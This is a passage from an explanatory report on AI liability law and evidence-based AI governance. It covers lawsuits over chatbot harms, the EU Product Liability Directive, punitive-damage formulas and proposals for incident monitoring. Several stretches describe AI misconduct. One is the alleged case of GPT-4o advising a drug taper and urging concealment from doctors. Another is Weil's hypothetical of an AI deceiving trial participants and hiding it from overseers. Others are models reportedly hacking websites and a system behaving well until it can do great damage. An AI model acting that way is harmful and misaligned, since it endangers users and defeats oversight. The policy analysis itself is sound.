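That exception narrows his disagreement with supporters of approval regulation. A frontier model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be much closer to the exception than the everyday algorithms he mostly had in mind in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The two sides still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thierer wants critics to show the risk with an analysis that also counts the benefits, while advocates of affirmative safety want the developer to show that the risk is low. His argument about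 learning also assumes that society can survive its mistakes and correct them.

### What an injured person must prove

The main legal routes to compensation are negligence, product liability and strict liability. A 2026 case shows how they differ. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes the death of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old Seattle software engineer with severe epilepsy. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing her anti-seizure drug, which she feared was affecting her speech in job interviews. According to her parents' lawsuit, GPT-4o wrote a schedule for going from her full dose to zero in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died about two days after her last dose. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence.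 No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

To win a negligence claim, the parents must show that OpenAI owed their daughter a duty of reasonable care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her death. Whether OpenAI breached the duty will depend on what a careful developer would have done. Her neurologist told *The New York Times* that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice, but he was describing the standard for doctors. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball notes that lawyers have long struggled to say what standard of care applies to software developers.

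OpenAI could not win a negligence case just by showing that its competitors were no more careful. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already count in court as evidence of what is reasonable.

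Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. The parents would have to show that a defect in ChatGPT caused the death. A defect can be in the manufacture of a particular item, in the design, or in the warnings. The parents' claim concerns design, and Ball explains that US courts have tended to judge designs by weighing risk against usefulness since influential guidance for judges changed in 1998. This makes a design claim more like negligence than many people assume. The parents would probably argue that OpenAI could have built a model that referred such questions to a doctor. OpenAI has stressed that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, but a general warning helps little if the chatbot then advises the user to withhold information from her doctors.

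The parents also have to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product, because services and speech fall under different rules. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides for lawyers, explains that if a chatbot counts as a product, a well-developed and possibly punitive body of law applies. Courts may not need to decide this for all software. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a practice guide, describes courts asking whether a particular feature works like a safety mechanism or another conventional product component.

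Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, defendants are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gives the examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* of a neighbour who keeps a tiger and a company that blasts with dynamite. The claimant has to show that the activity is uncommon, that it creates large risks even when people take care, and that it caused the injury. Wan's parents would struggle to show the first, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to frontier AI anyway. He argues that courts would avoid a technical dispute about reasonable care, and that developers would be rewarded for finding new safety measures, whereas negligence law requires only established ones.

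All three routes require proof of causation, which is harder to prove here because people with epilepsy can die suddenly even if they take their medicine. In this case, a test after death found the drug at about one-fifth of the minimum usual therapeutic level, which helps the parents, and the chat history shows what the model told her. Few victims of a cyberattack or a cloned voice would have evidence this good.

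### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

Most of the leading chatbot cases are still at an early stage. In 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases against the company, including the Raines', and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge.

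Other suits concern violence against third parties. In April, a federal judge refused to throw out a case brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The ruling was procedural and decided only that the case could run alongside a separate one for the mother's estate (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI is also trying to end lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still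 Fail*).

A lawsuit can make facts public even before it is finished. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of conversations between ChatGPT and an 18-year-old who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fought to keep the conversations secret. The judge allowed only narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons.

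Governments are also using existing law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also complain about its collection of children's data and about AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A state that sues over deceptive claims generally does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death, so it avoids the hardest part of a case like Wan's.

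The states are following a strategy that has worked against social media companies. In 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta's products harmful to children. A New Mexico judge then added more than $500 million to a $375 million award and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). Meta is appealing both verdicts, so the strategy could still fail.

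At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and plans to subpoena other organisations. The companies had come under scrutiny after several of their models hacked into websites. The FTC can demand these documents without waiting for an injured person to sue. But it has not found that either company broke the law, and it is examining incidents that have already happened.

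### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European claimants will soon have an easier task than American ones. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for the EU the question that OpenAI is contesting in Florida. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

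The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the company was careless. Once the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company may then try to disprove it.

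If someone in Germany died after following similar advice from a model released in 2027, the family could rely on these presumptions. The directive compensates only individuals, mainly for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so it would not compensate a hospital that cancelled operations after a cyberattack. A developer may also escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can limit this defence. This defence could matter for frontier models because their developers do not fully understand them. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier too, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

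### Weil's proposal for pricing catastrophe

These remedies work only if somebody survives to sue and the company can pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the legal system. He would make the developer pay for that risk earlier, by having courts award punitive damages on top of compensation when its system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

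In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion). Split among the 100 participants, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

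Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one claimant's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, here $2 billion. C_P is the claimant's compensatory damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. C_P / C_T is therefore $100,000 divided by $10 million, or 1/100. E_P measures how closely the claimant's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. If every injury has the same link to the catastrophic risk, E_P / E_A is 1 and each claimant gets $20 million.

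Suppose only half of the participants were harmed by the system's deception (E_P = 1) and the other half by an ordinary dosing error (E_P = 0.2). The average, E_A, is 0.6. Each victim of the deception would receive about $33.3 million and each victim of the dosing error about $6.7 million, for the same total of $2 billion. The developer therefore pays more for the kind of accident that reveals a serious danger.

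The word "expected" in the definition of C_T greatly affects the size of the award. If the clinical trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong, and the court set C_T at the $10 million of harm that occurred, it would award $2 billion in punitive damages. The developer's expected punitive damages would then be only $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. For the expected damages to equal the risk, the court would have to set C_T at $1 million (a tenth of $10 million) and award $20 billion. Weil suggests that setting C_T is mostly a matter of measuring the harm the system actually did, which would produce the lower award. The higher award would bankrupt a developer with $10 billion in assets, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

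US law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that most AI accidents would not qualify. A state could drop that requirement, but it could not remove the constitutional limit on the size of awards. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards of ten times the compensatory damages or more would satisfy due process, and in Weil's example each claimant receives 200 times the compensatory damages.

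Estimating N is harder still. Weil suggests testing whether the model could cause a catastrophe in each of several ways and how likely it would be to do so, then adding up the results. The sum would be a minimum because it leaves out any untested route. He points out that regulators need a similar estimate before they have seen the system fail. This is a fair reply, but his method gives juries only part of the benefit of hindsight, because they would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. Experts could use the accident to decide where to look, but the accident itself could not raise their estimate of the probability.

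The proposal also depends on smaller accidents that reveal a catastrophic risk, which Weil calls warning shots. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he acknowledges that developers might eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe, so he gives great weight to the link between the two. But that weighting has no effect if no smaller accidents occur. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never generate a punitive award, and people who worry about loss of control fear this kind of system most.

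### What Character.AI could pay

The litigation against Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, is a small test of whether an AI company can pay for harm. Families sued the company over suicides and other psychological harm to teenagers. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several of these cases, on undisclosed terms. The families could name Google as a defendant because Character.AI's founders had returned there in 2024 under a deal worth about $2.7 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

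Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each (Abraham, 2026, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*). In December it announced the sale of its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, and of a technology licence to Disney for $20 million. A judge still has to approve both sales, and a hearing is due on 7 December (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*).

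Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, but the two sales would raise only $44.7 million in cash. If ten more families each won $10 million in court, their claims would total more than twice that sum, and secured lenders and bankruptcy costs would usually be paid first. Buyers in such sales also tend to take the business free of most earlier claims. The app can therefore continue operating under a new owner while people it injured recover little.

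The lawsuits may not have caused the collapse, since Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its situation is also not typical of frontier developers, several of which could easily pay damages for a single death. But a young company's valuation can disappear before a court reaches a verdict, and not every claimant will be able to sue a wealthy company like Google as well. Shavell's judgment-proof problem can therefore arise with harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

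### Objections and replies

Causation is much harder to prove when other people's decisions come between the model and the harm. OpenAI relies on this in its defence in the Florida cases, and a claimant may also have to rule out other models and ordinary internet searches. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures. A legislature could adopt the same principle for AI, but it would not cover every case. In Weil's example, a company publishes its model's weights, foreign competitors learn from them, and this pushes a rival into a careless release. No court would hold the first company liable, and Weil concedes that open release may need direct regulation.

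Courts are also slow compared with AI development. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT the day after Wan is thought to have died, more than eight months before her parents sued. If the case reaches trial, the jury will judge a model that OpenAI replaced long ago. Weil replies that companies respond to the liability they expect, so the law can influence them well before any verdict. Character.AI barred minors from its platform while facing lawsuits, though it was also under pressure from regulators and the press. The rules have to be clear for companies to anticipate liability, so Weil wants legislatures to settle them early instead of leaving judges to develop them case by case.

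A more troubling objection is that liability can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own models. Suppose a developer tests whether its model gives dangerous advice about medicines, finds that it sometimes does, and releases it with an imperfect fix. If a user dies, the test report is evidence that the company knew of the danger. Chambers warns that defendants may have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments even in cases they eventually win. The states suing OpenAI already cite whistleblowers and the company's own admissions. A cautious lawyer might advise staff to run fewer tests or write less down. Losing that information would be serious, because the public depends on frontier developers for much of what it knows about these dangers.

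Negligence law offers a partial answer, since a company can be liable for risks it should have known about, and failing to test can itself be careless. But a jury will find it easier to condemn a company that ignored a written warning than one that never looked for the risk. Strict liability works better, because a developer that must pay for harm regardless of what it knew saves money by finding the fault first. Punitive damages could again discourage developers from looking, because evidence that they knew of a catastrophic risk would increase the award. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about record-keeping. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of governance can reduce a company's exposure to liability. However, governments already inspect nuclear operators closely, so these companies have less freedom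 to avoid looking for risks.

Compulsory insurance would help with both ignorance and bankruptcy. Weil proposes requiring developers to carry more cover as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. The insurer would have the reasons Logue described to demand evidence of safety before selling cover, and victims could collect from the insurer if the developer went bankrupt. Weil admits that the scheme is partly ex ante regulation, because a developer that could not buy cover or raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its model.

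Insurers can learn to price chatbot injuries as claims accumulate, but they have no claims history for an AI catastrophe. Ball observes that good quantitative models of such risks do not exist, and he thinks that liability alone gives managers only a weak reason to guard against them. He suggests that a collective scheme like the one for US nuclear power may eventually be the answer. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators must buy insurance, and the law caps their liability for an accident. Kierans and colleagues favour a similar cap for AI developers that earn a safety certificate. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A cap would shift the cost of the worst outcomes to the public and remove much of the developer's reason to prevent them.

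## The empirical "Third Way"

An agency setting a safety standard and an insurer setting a premium both need to know how often frontier models cause serious harm, and neither has good figures. Supporters of empirical governance want the law to produce those figures first, and then to base the strictness of the rules on them.

### Who uses the label

It is not established who coined "Third Way" for this idea. A close early match is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a statement that Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, seventeen researchers in all, published on 24 September 2024. The statement describes one extreme position that calls for strong regulation and another that calls for none, and supports "a third approach, an evidence-based approach". Harvard Law School's *Radical Optionality* (2025), a notice for a talk by Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, calls a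 related strategy "a third option".

The phrase "third way" has other uses in AI policy. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* argues for more competition and less concentrated power in the technology industry. It probably predates the 2024 statement, since it refers to a British competition law that was still a bill. In the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), the "third way" is Europe's position between America and China. The think tank Third Way published Sexton's case for mandatory vetting. A politician who endorses a third way on AI could therefore mean any of several policies, some of which have little to do with evidence.

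### The evidence cycle

The proposals for empirical governance share a procedure, although few of them spell out every step.

The third way begins with deciding what would count as danger. Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers and policymakers to draw up a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to suitable responses. People who disagree about the future could still agree on such a plan. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a model will soon be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and another thinks the chance is 1%. Both can support a rule that takes effect only if a model does so in a test.

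Developers and outside testers then measure the danger by evaluating the model before release and monitoring how people use it afterwards. When something goes wrong, somebody files an incident report, but this reporting is currently weak. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, categorise, monitor and report AI incidents inconsistently, so two developers with identical safety records could report very different numbers of incidents. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking harms.

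Next, the authority compares the results with triggers that it set in advance. It can't simply count reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes up three things, which can be written as a product:

reported incidents = uses of the system × harms per use × share of harms that people report

If use of a model doubles, incident reports will double even if the model is exactly as safe as before. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that people who look only at incident reports will probably conclude that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is just becoming more common. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate trends in harm and in use separately, then sort each type of incident into a category such as "escalating" or "receding". They also include an "unclassifiable"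 category, which an agency may find hard to use when it is under pressure to give an answer.

Finally, the rules change. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs. Such a commitment could also relax a rule after a long enough period without trouble.

### One cycle for a hypothetical model

Suppose a company has built an agent that carries out office tasks, such as ordering stock and paying invoices. The company and an agency agree to count as an incident any action that the customer did not authorise and that destroys data or costs more than $1,000. They set three triggers:

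- If the agent fails in this way on more than 1 in 1,000 test tasks, the company can't release it.
- If customers suffer more than 10 incidents per million tasks in any quarter, the company must add safeguards to whatever is causing them.
- If the rate then stays below 10 per million for four quarters, the agency reviews whether those safeguards are still needed.

Testers give the agent 10,000 tasks, many designed to get it to exceed its instructions, and it fails 4. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate on tasks like these is below 1 in 1,000, so the company releases the agent. Customers then report incidents, and an auditor checks the company's payment and deletion records to estimate how many went unreported.

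| Quarter | Tasks | Reports | Share reported | Estimated incidents | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 40 | 25% | 160 | 8 |
| 2 | 60 million | 180 | 50% | 360 | 6 |
| 3 | 80 million | 600 | 50% | 1,200 | 15 |
| 4 | 100 million | 250 | 50% | 500 | 5 |

In the second quarter, reports rise from 40 to 180 because customers are using the agent three times as much and the company has added a button that makes reporting easier. The rate of harm per task has fallen by 25%, but the total number of incidents has still more than doubled. The agency therefore has to decide whether it cares about the risk per task or the total harm to society. The trigger in this example uses risk per task, which suits a company that is growing quickly.

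In the third quarter, the company connects the agent to a new payment service, and the agent starts paying fraudulent invoices. The rate passes 10 per million. Under the second trigger, the agent has to ask the customer before it makes any payment through that service. In the fourth quarter, the rate falls to 5.

The agency can't yet be sure that the new safeguard caused the improvement, because the company may also have retrained the agent. To find out, it could let the company drop the confirmation step for a random tenth of customers, perhaps only for small payments. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) favour this sort of experiment in *The Stories We Govern By*, where they call for governments to test policies through pilot programmes and refine them according to the outcomes. If the confirmations make no difference, the agency can abolish them and spare customers the extra step. Meanwhile,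 the testers add fraudulent invoices to the tests for the company's next model.

The example works because the incidents are frequent enough to count and small enough to survive. It would not be sensible to wait for engineered epidemics to reach a certain number per million tasks before acting. For a danger of that kind, the trigger would have to be a test result or a near miss, and the procedure would depend on the quality of the tests.

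### Bommasani and colleagues: evidence for policy, and policy for evidence

The 2024 statement appeared during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed the bill five days later. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of risk before pursuing "highly committal" policy, because a law passed without a clear understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. They were readier to support transparency requirements, which would constrain developers less and might cover a model's capabilities, red-teaming results, and incidents such as the theft of a model's weights.

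They also wanted studies to measure marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology, such as a search engine. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine and 12% can do so with a new model. The model's marginal effect is 2 percentage points. Reporting only that 12% succeeded with the model would be accurate but would greatly exaggerate its contribution.

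But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose five successive models each raise the success rate by 2 points. No model looks especially dangerous compared with its predecessor, but the success rate with the fifth is 20%, twice the rate with the search engine. An agency that used marginal risk would do better to keep the original baseline than to update it with each new model.

Bommasani and 19 other scholars developed the approach in a 2025 paper in *Science*. They wanted policy to draw on evidence and to help produce it faster. In Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), an interview about this work, Bommasani gives the example of a safe harbour, which would legally protect outside researchers who get around a model's safeguards in good faith to find faults. Some cybersecurity researchers already have similar protection. He also thinks AI needs its own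 standard for credible evidence, since standards vary by field, with public health relying mostly on observation and economic policy also allowing forecasts.

He said that self-driving cars were gradually getting safer, but that he had "no idea" whether language models were. He also acknowledged that there was little evidence about which AI policies improved outcomes. An agency following the evidence cycle needs to know both whether the models are dangerous and whether its rules work. Otherwise, it may tighten an ineffective rule every time the danger grows.

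### The California report: evidence without victims

After the veto, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), counts historical comparison, modelling and simulation as evidence, along with harms already observed.

If only observed harm counts as evidence, an agency has to wait for victims before it can act. But engineers can estimate how long a cyberattack would leave a region without electricity and roughly how many hospital patients would die as a result. Under the California report's approach, such an estimate could support a rule even if no model had ever attacked a power grid.

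Oldenburg and Papyshev put more weight on what has actually happened. Under their "pragmatic governance", officials would collect and publish cases in which AI systems had caused harm or unexpected benefits, and derive principles from them. They don't exclude foresight, but they would treat a catastrophic scenario as a hypothesis to test and debate rather than as the main basis for policy. They criticise the EU's AI Act for assuming that officials can identify risks in advance and that those risks will stay stable across contexts.

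Broader evidence is also easier to dispute. A simulation depends on its assumptions, and a historical comparison depends on what the writer chooses to look at. Writers on empirical governance, for example, draw two different lessons from nuclear power. Oldenburg and Papyshev admire the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which revises its safety rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima and models risks that have not yet materialised. Winter and Bullock, explaining why a hands-off approach appeals to people, write that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Both may be right, since the rules could have made reactors safer while keeping a cleaner source of energy out of use. Anyone citing nuclear history as evidence about AI has to say which of these outcomes they are counting.

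### Stoica's AI Safety Management System

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, signed the 2024 statement, but his own proposal gives much more weight to what happens after release. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, published by *Fortune* in May, Stoica (2026) objects to regulating AI systems by their capabilities. He argues that everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes what people do. For consequential activities such as driving and medicine, the law also requires basic qualifications, continuing oversight and investigations when something goes wrong.

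He proposes an "AI Safety Management System" based on three principles. Independent assessors should continuously examine how AI systems behave in the real world, with tests before release as a baseline. Regulation should target demonstrable harms and avoid burdens that favour large companies over start-ups and open-source developers. Obligations should increase with a system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. Developers that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly would get a safe harbour, which might make them more willing to investigate their own models.

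Stoica's main argument is that no test can cover every task, tool and setting a system might encounter. Some of those tools will not exist until after the test. In the invented example, the agent passed its tests without cheating, and the trouble began when the company connected it to a new payment service.

Stoica's comparison with people is less convincing. A reckless driver endangers the people on one road at a time, whereas every copy of a model has the same faults, and millions of customers can encounter them on the same day. Fear of punishment also deters people, but for an AI system it has to work through the developer, and a judgment-proof developer has less to fear. A medical licence is also more than a baseline to improve on later, because someone who fails the examinations can't practise at all. An advocate of approval regulation could accept the analogy and ask for the same treatment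 of the most dangerous models. Stoica's best reply is probably that a doctor's examination tests for a known job, while a general-purpose model has no fixed one.

He also says that conduct illegal for a person should be illegal when an AI system carries it out or enables it, and that regulation should not go further. He probably means this as a limit on the conduct the law punishes, which would leave room for duties to provide information. Taken literally, it would rule out much of his own system, because people generally have no legal duty to submit to continuous assessment.

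The article does not say who would carry out the assessments or what results would lead to stricter obligations. Stoica has a commercial interest in the answers. He is co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, which ranks AI models, and of two other technology companies, Databricks and Anyscale. A law requiring continuous evaluation could increase demand for Arena's services.

### Radical optionality

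Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) begin with the government's ability to act. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the expertise, information channels and legal powers that a government would need to regulate well later. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announced their essay in April, lists four assumptions behind it:

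1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows much about what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large military and security implications will inevitably need some government oversight.
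4. Building institutions that can provide this oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption separates Winter and Bullock's view from simply waiting. They want governments to gather information now, through public disclosures and confidential reports, and later through independent audits. They argue that this need not burden companies much. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never put into effect, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock would also protect whistleblowers, improve security against theft, and pay for better testing and staff. The word "radical" refers to the budget. Because they consider the stakes comparable to those of the industrial revolution, they would have governments spend almost without limit on measures that might help,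 provided those measures don't slow innovation.

They also want rules that can change quickly. SB 1047's $100 million threshold was in the bill itself. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the full cost was higher. California would have needed a new bill to bring such models under the law, whereas an agency with the power to revise the definition could have done so much faster.

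Some invented numbers show when it makes sense to prepare and wait. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A strict rule would cost $10 billion in lost benefits, and would prevent $30 billion of harm if the danger is real. Imposing the rule today has an expected value of minus $1 billion (0.3 × $30 billion − $10 billion), so a legislature that had to choose now would do nothing. But suppose it could spend $200 million on an agency that will discover within a year whether the danger is real. Some harm will have occurred by then, so a rule will prevent only $24 billion. The legislature will impose it only if the danger is real, which makes waiting worth $4 billion:

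0.3 × ($24 billion − $10 billion) − $0.2 billion = $4 billion.

That is better than either regulating immediately or never regulating, but the result depends on the numbers. If the chance of danger is above about 61%, immediate regulation is best. If most of the harm will happen in the first year, so that a late rule prevents only $10 billion, the $200 million is wasted because the agency discovers the danger too late to gain anything by acting. The calculation also assumes that a year of study will settle the question, though for many AI risks a year may bring only more ambiguous test results.

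Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a government with more capacity to regulate may use it too soon. They propose legislative and executive oversight of the agencies and prefer measures that are hard to abuse, such as testing and hiring. For the same reason, they don't recommend broader emergency powers. Omitting these powers is reasonable given that some governments punish companies for political reasons, but if a catastrophe were suddenly imminent, the agency might understand the danger better than anyone and have no legal means of stopping an AI system's release. An if-then rule adopted beforehand could provide those means, if the legislature had foreseen the right condition.

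### Where the versions disagree

Suppose a pre-deployment evaluation shows that a new model helps novices through most of the steps for making a pathogen. Nobody knows whether the novices could finish the remaining steps, and the model has not yet harmed anyone.

Bommasani and colleagues would ask how the novices performed with a search engine. They would treat a large difference as serious evidence even though no one had been harmed, because they want to use laboratory tests as early warning. An agency following the California report could also simulate an outbreak. Stoica would treat the test as a baseline, but his emphasis on demonstrable harm suggests he would be reluctant to stop the release. Winter and Bullock would want officials to already have the results and staff who could interpret them. The law in force would determine whether those officials could act. Unlike affirmative safety,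 none of the four proposals clearly requires the developer to keep the model off the market.

Sexton supports continuous evaluation but still wants a test to act as a gate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would introduce such a gate gradually. According to Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026), he proposed in July that companies submit frontier models to an industry-funded standards body, voluntarily at first, and that review become a requirement for selling them once the process had proved itself. Under this plan, the rules tighten based on how well the reviews work, so they could tighten even as models became safer, or stay voluntary as models became more dangerous if the reviewers performed badly.

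The versions differ most over what should happen while the evidence is missing, which may be for years. Stoica would leave developers fairly free, subject to monitoring. Winter and Bullock would also leave them free for now but have the state prepare intensively. Bommasani and colleagues would fund research and make developers more transparent, but hold off on the laws that commit governments most. Critiques such as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warn that demands for evidence can become a reason for delay.

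### Is it only a mixture?

A sceptic could say that the "Third Way" merely combines the two older approaches, and some proposals do so openly. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Dynamic Governance Model" that adds ex ante measures to existing ex post mechanisms. In Fathom's market of private certifiers, presented in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, developers would meet standards in return for protection from liability. Bullock (2026) calls radical optionality compatible with Weil's liability proposals and private regulation.

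The sceptic is right that empirical governance adds no third kind of legal tool, because any legal duty has to apply before harm, after it, or both. But two governments can use the same tools and still regulate differently. Under the joint system that Shavell favoured, the regulator already knows the average danger, whereas a regulator following the evidence cycle has to gather evidence to find out, and next year's standard depends on what it learns.

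This leads to some policies that would make little sense in a simple mixture. One is the random experiment with the payment confirmations, in which the agency treats similar customers differently to learn whether a rule works. Another is a safe harbour for disclosure. A government interested only in deterrence would use a developer's incident reports against the developer, while one that also wants information may give up some deterrence to get more reports. An agency might also require detailed data about a model that has never harmed anyone, because it needs to know what normal use looks like.

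All this depends on the rules changing. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the choice between acting now and waiting, arguing that legislatures can correct a bad rule. But they concede that agreement on regulation is hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If tightening or relaxing a rule takes a new act of Congress, it will seldom happen, regardless of the evidence.

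A proposal therefore more plausibly counts as a distinct approach if it states in advance what evidence will change the rules and gives somebody the power to change them. By that standard, most current versions are incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues call for a blueprint of conditions and responses but do not provide one. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules without settling which conditions should trigger them, and Stoica's article contains no triggers. A law that required developers to collect evidence, but left a future legislature to decide what to do with it, would be useful as ordinary disclosure regulation, not as a distinct approach.

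## Evidence-gathering laws now in force

A few governments already require frontier developers to produce evidence about their models without making them wait for approval. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's strategy as starting with transparency and building the evidence that future regulation would need.

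New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but they do not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European laws are in force. All four laws collect evidence, but the American ones do little to ensure that the evidence changes the rules.

### What developers must disclose

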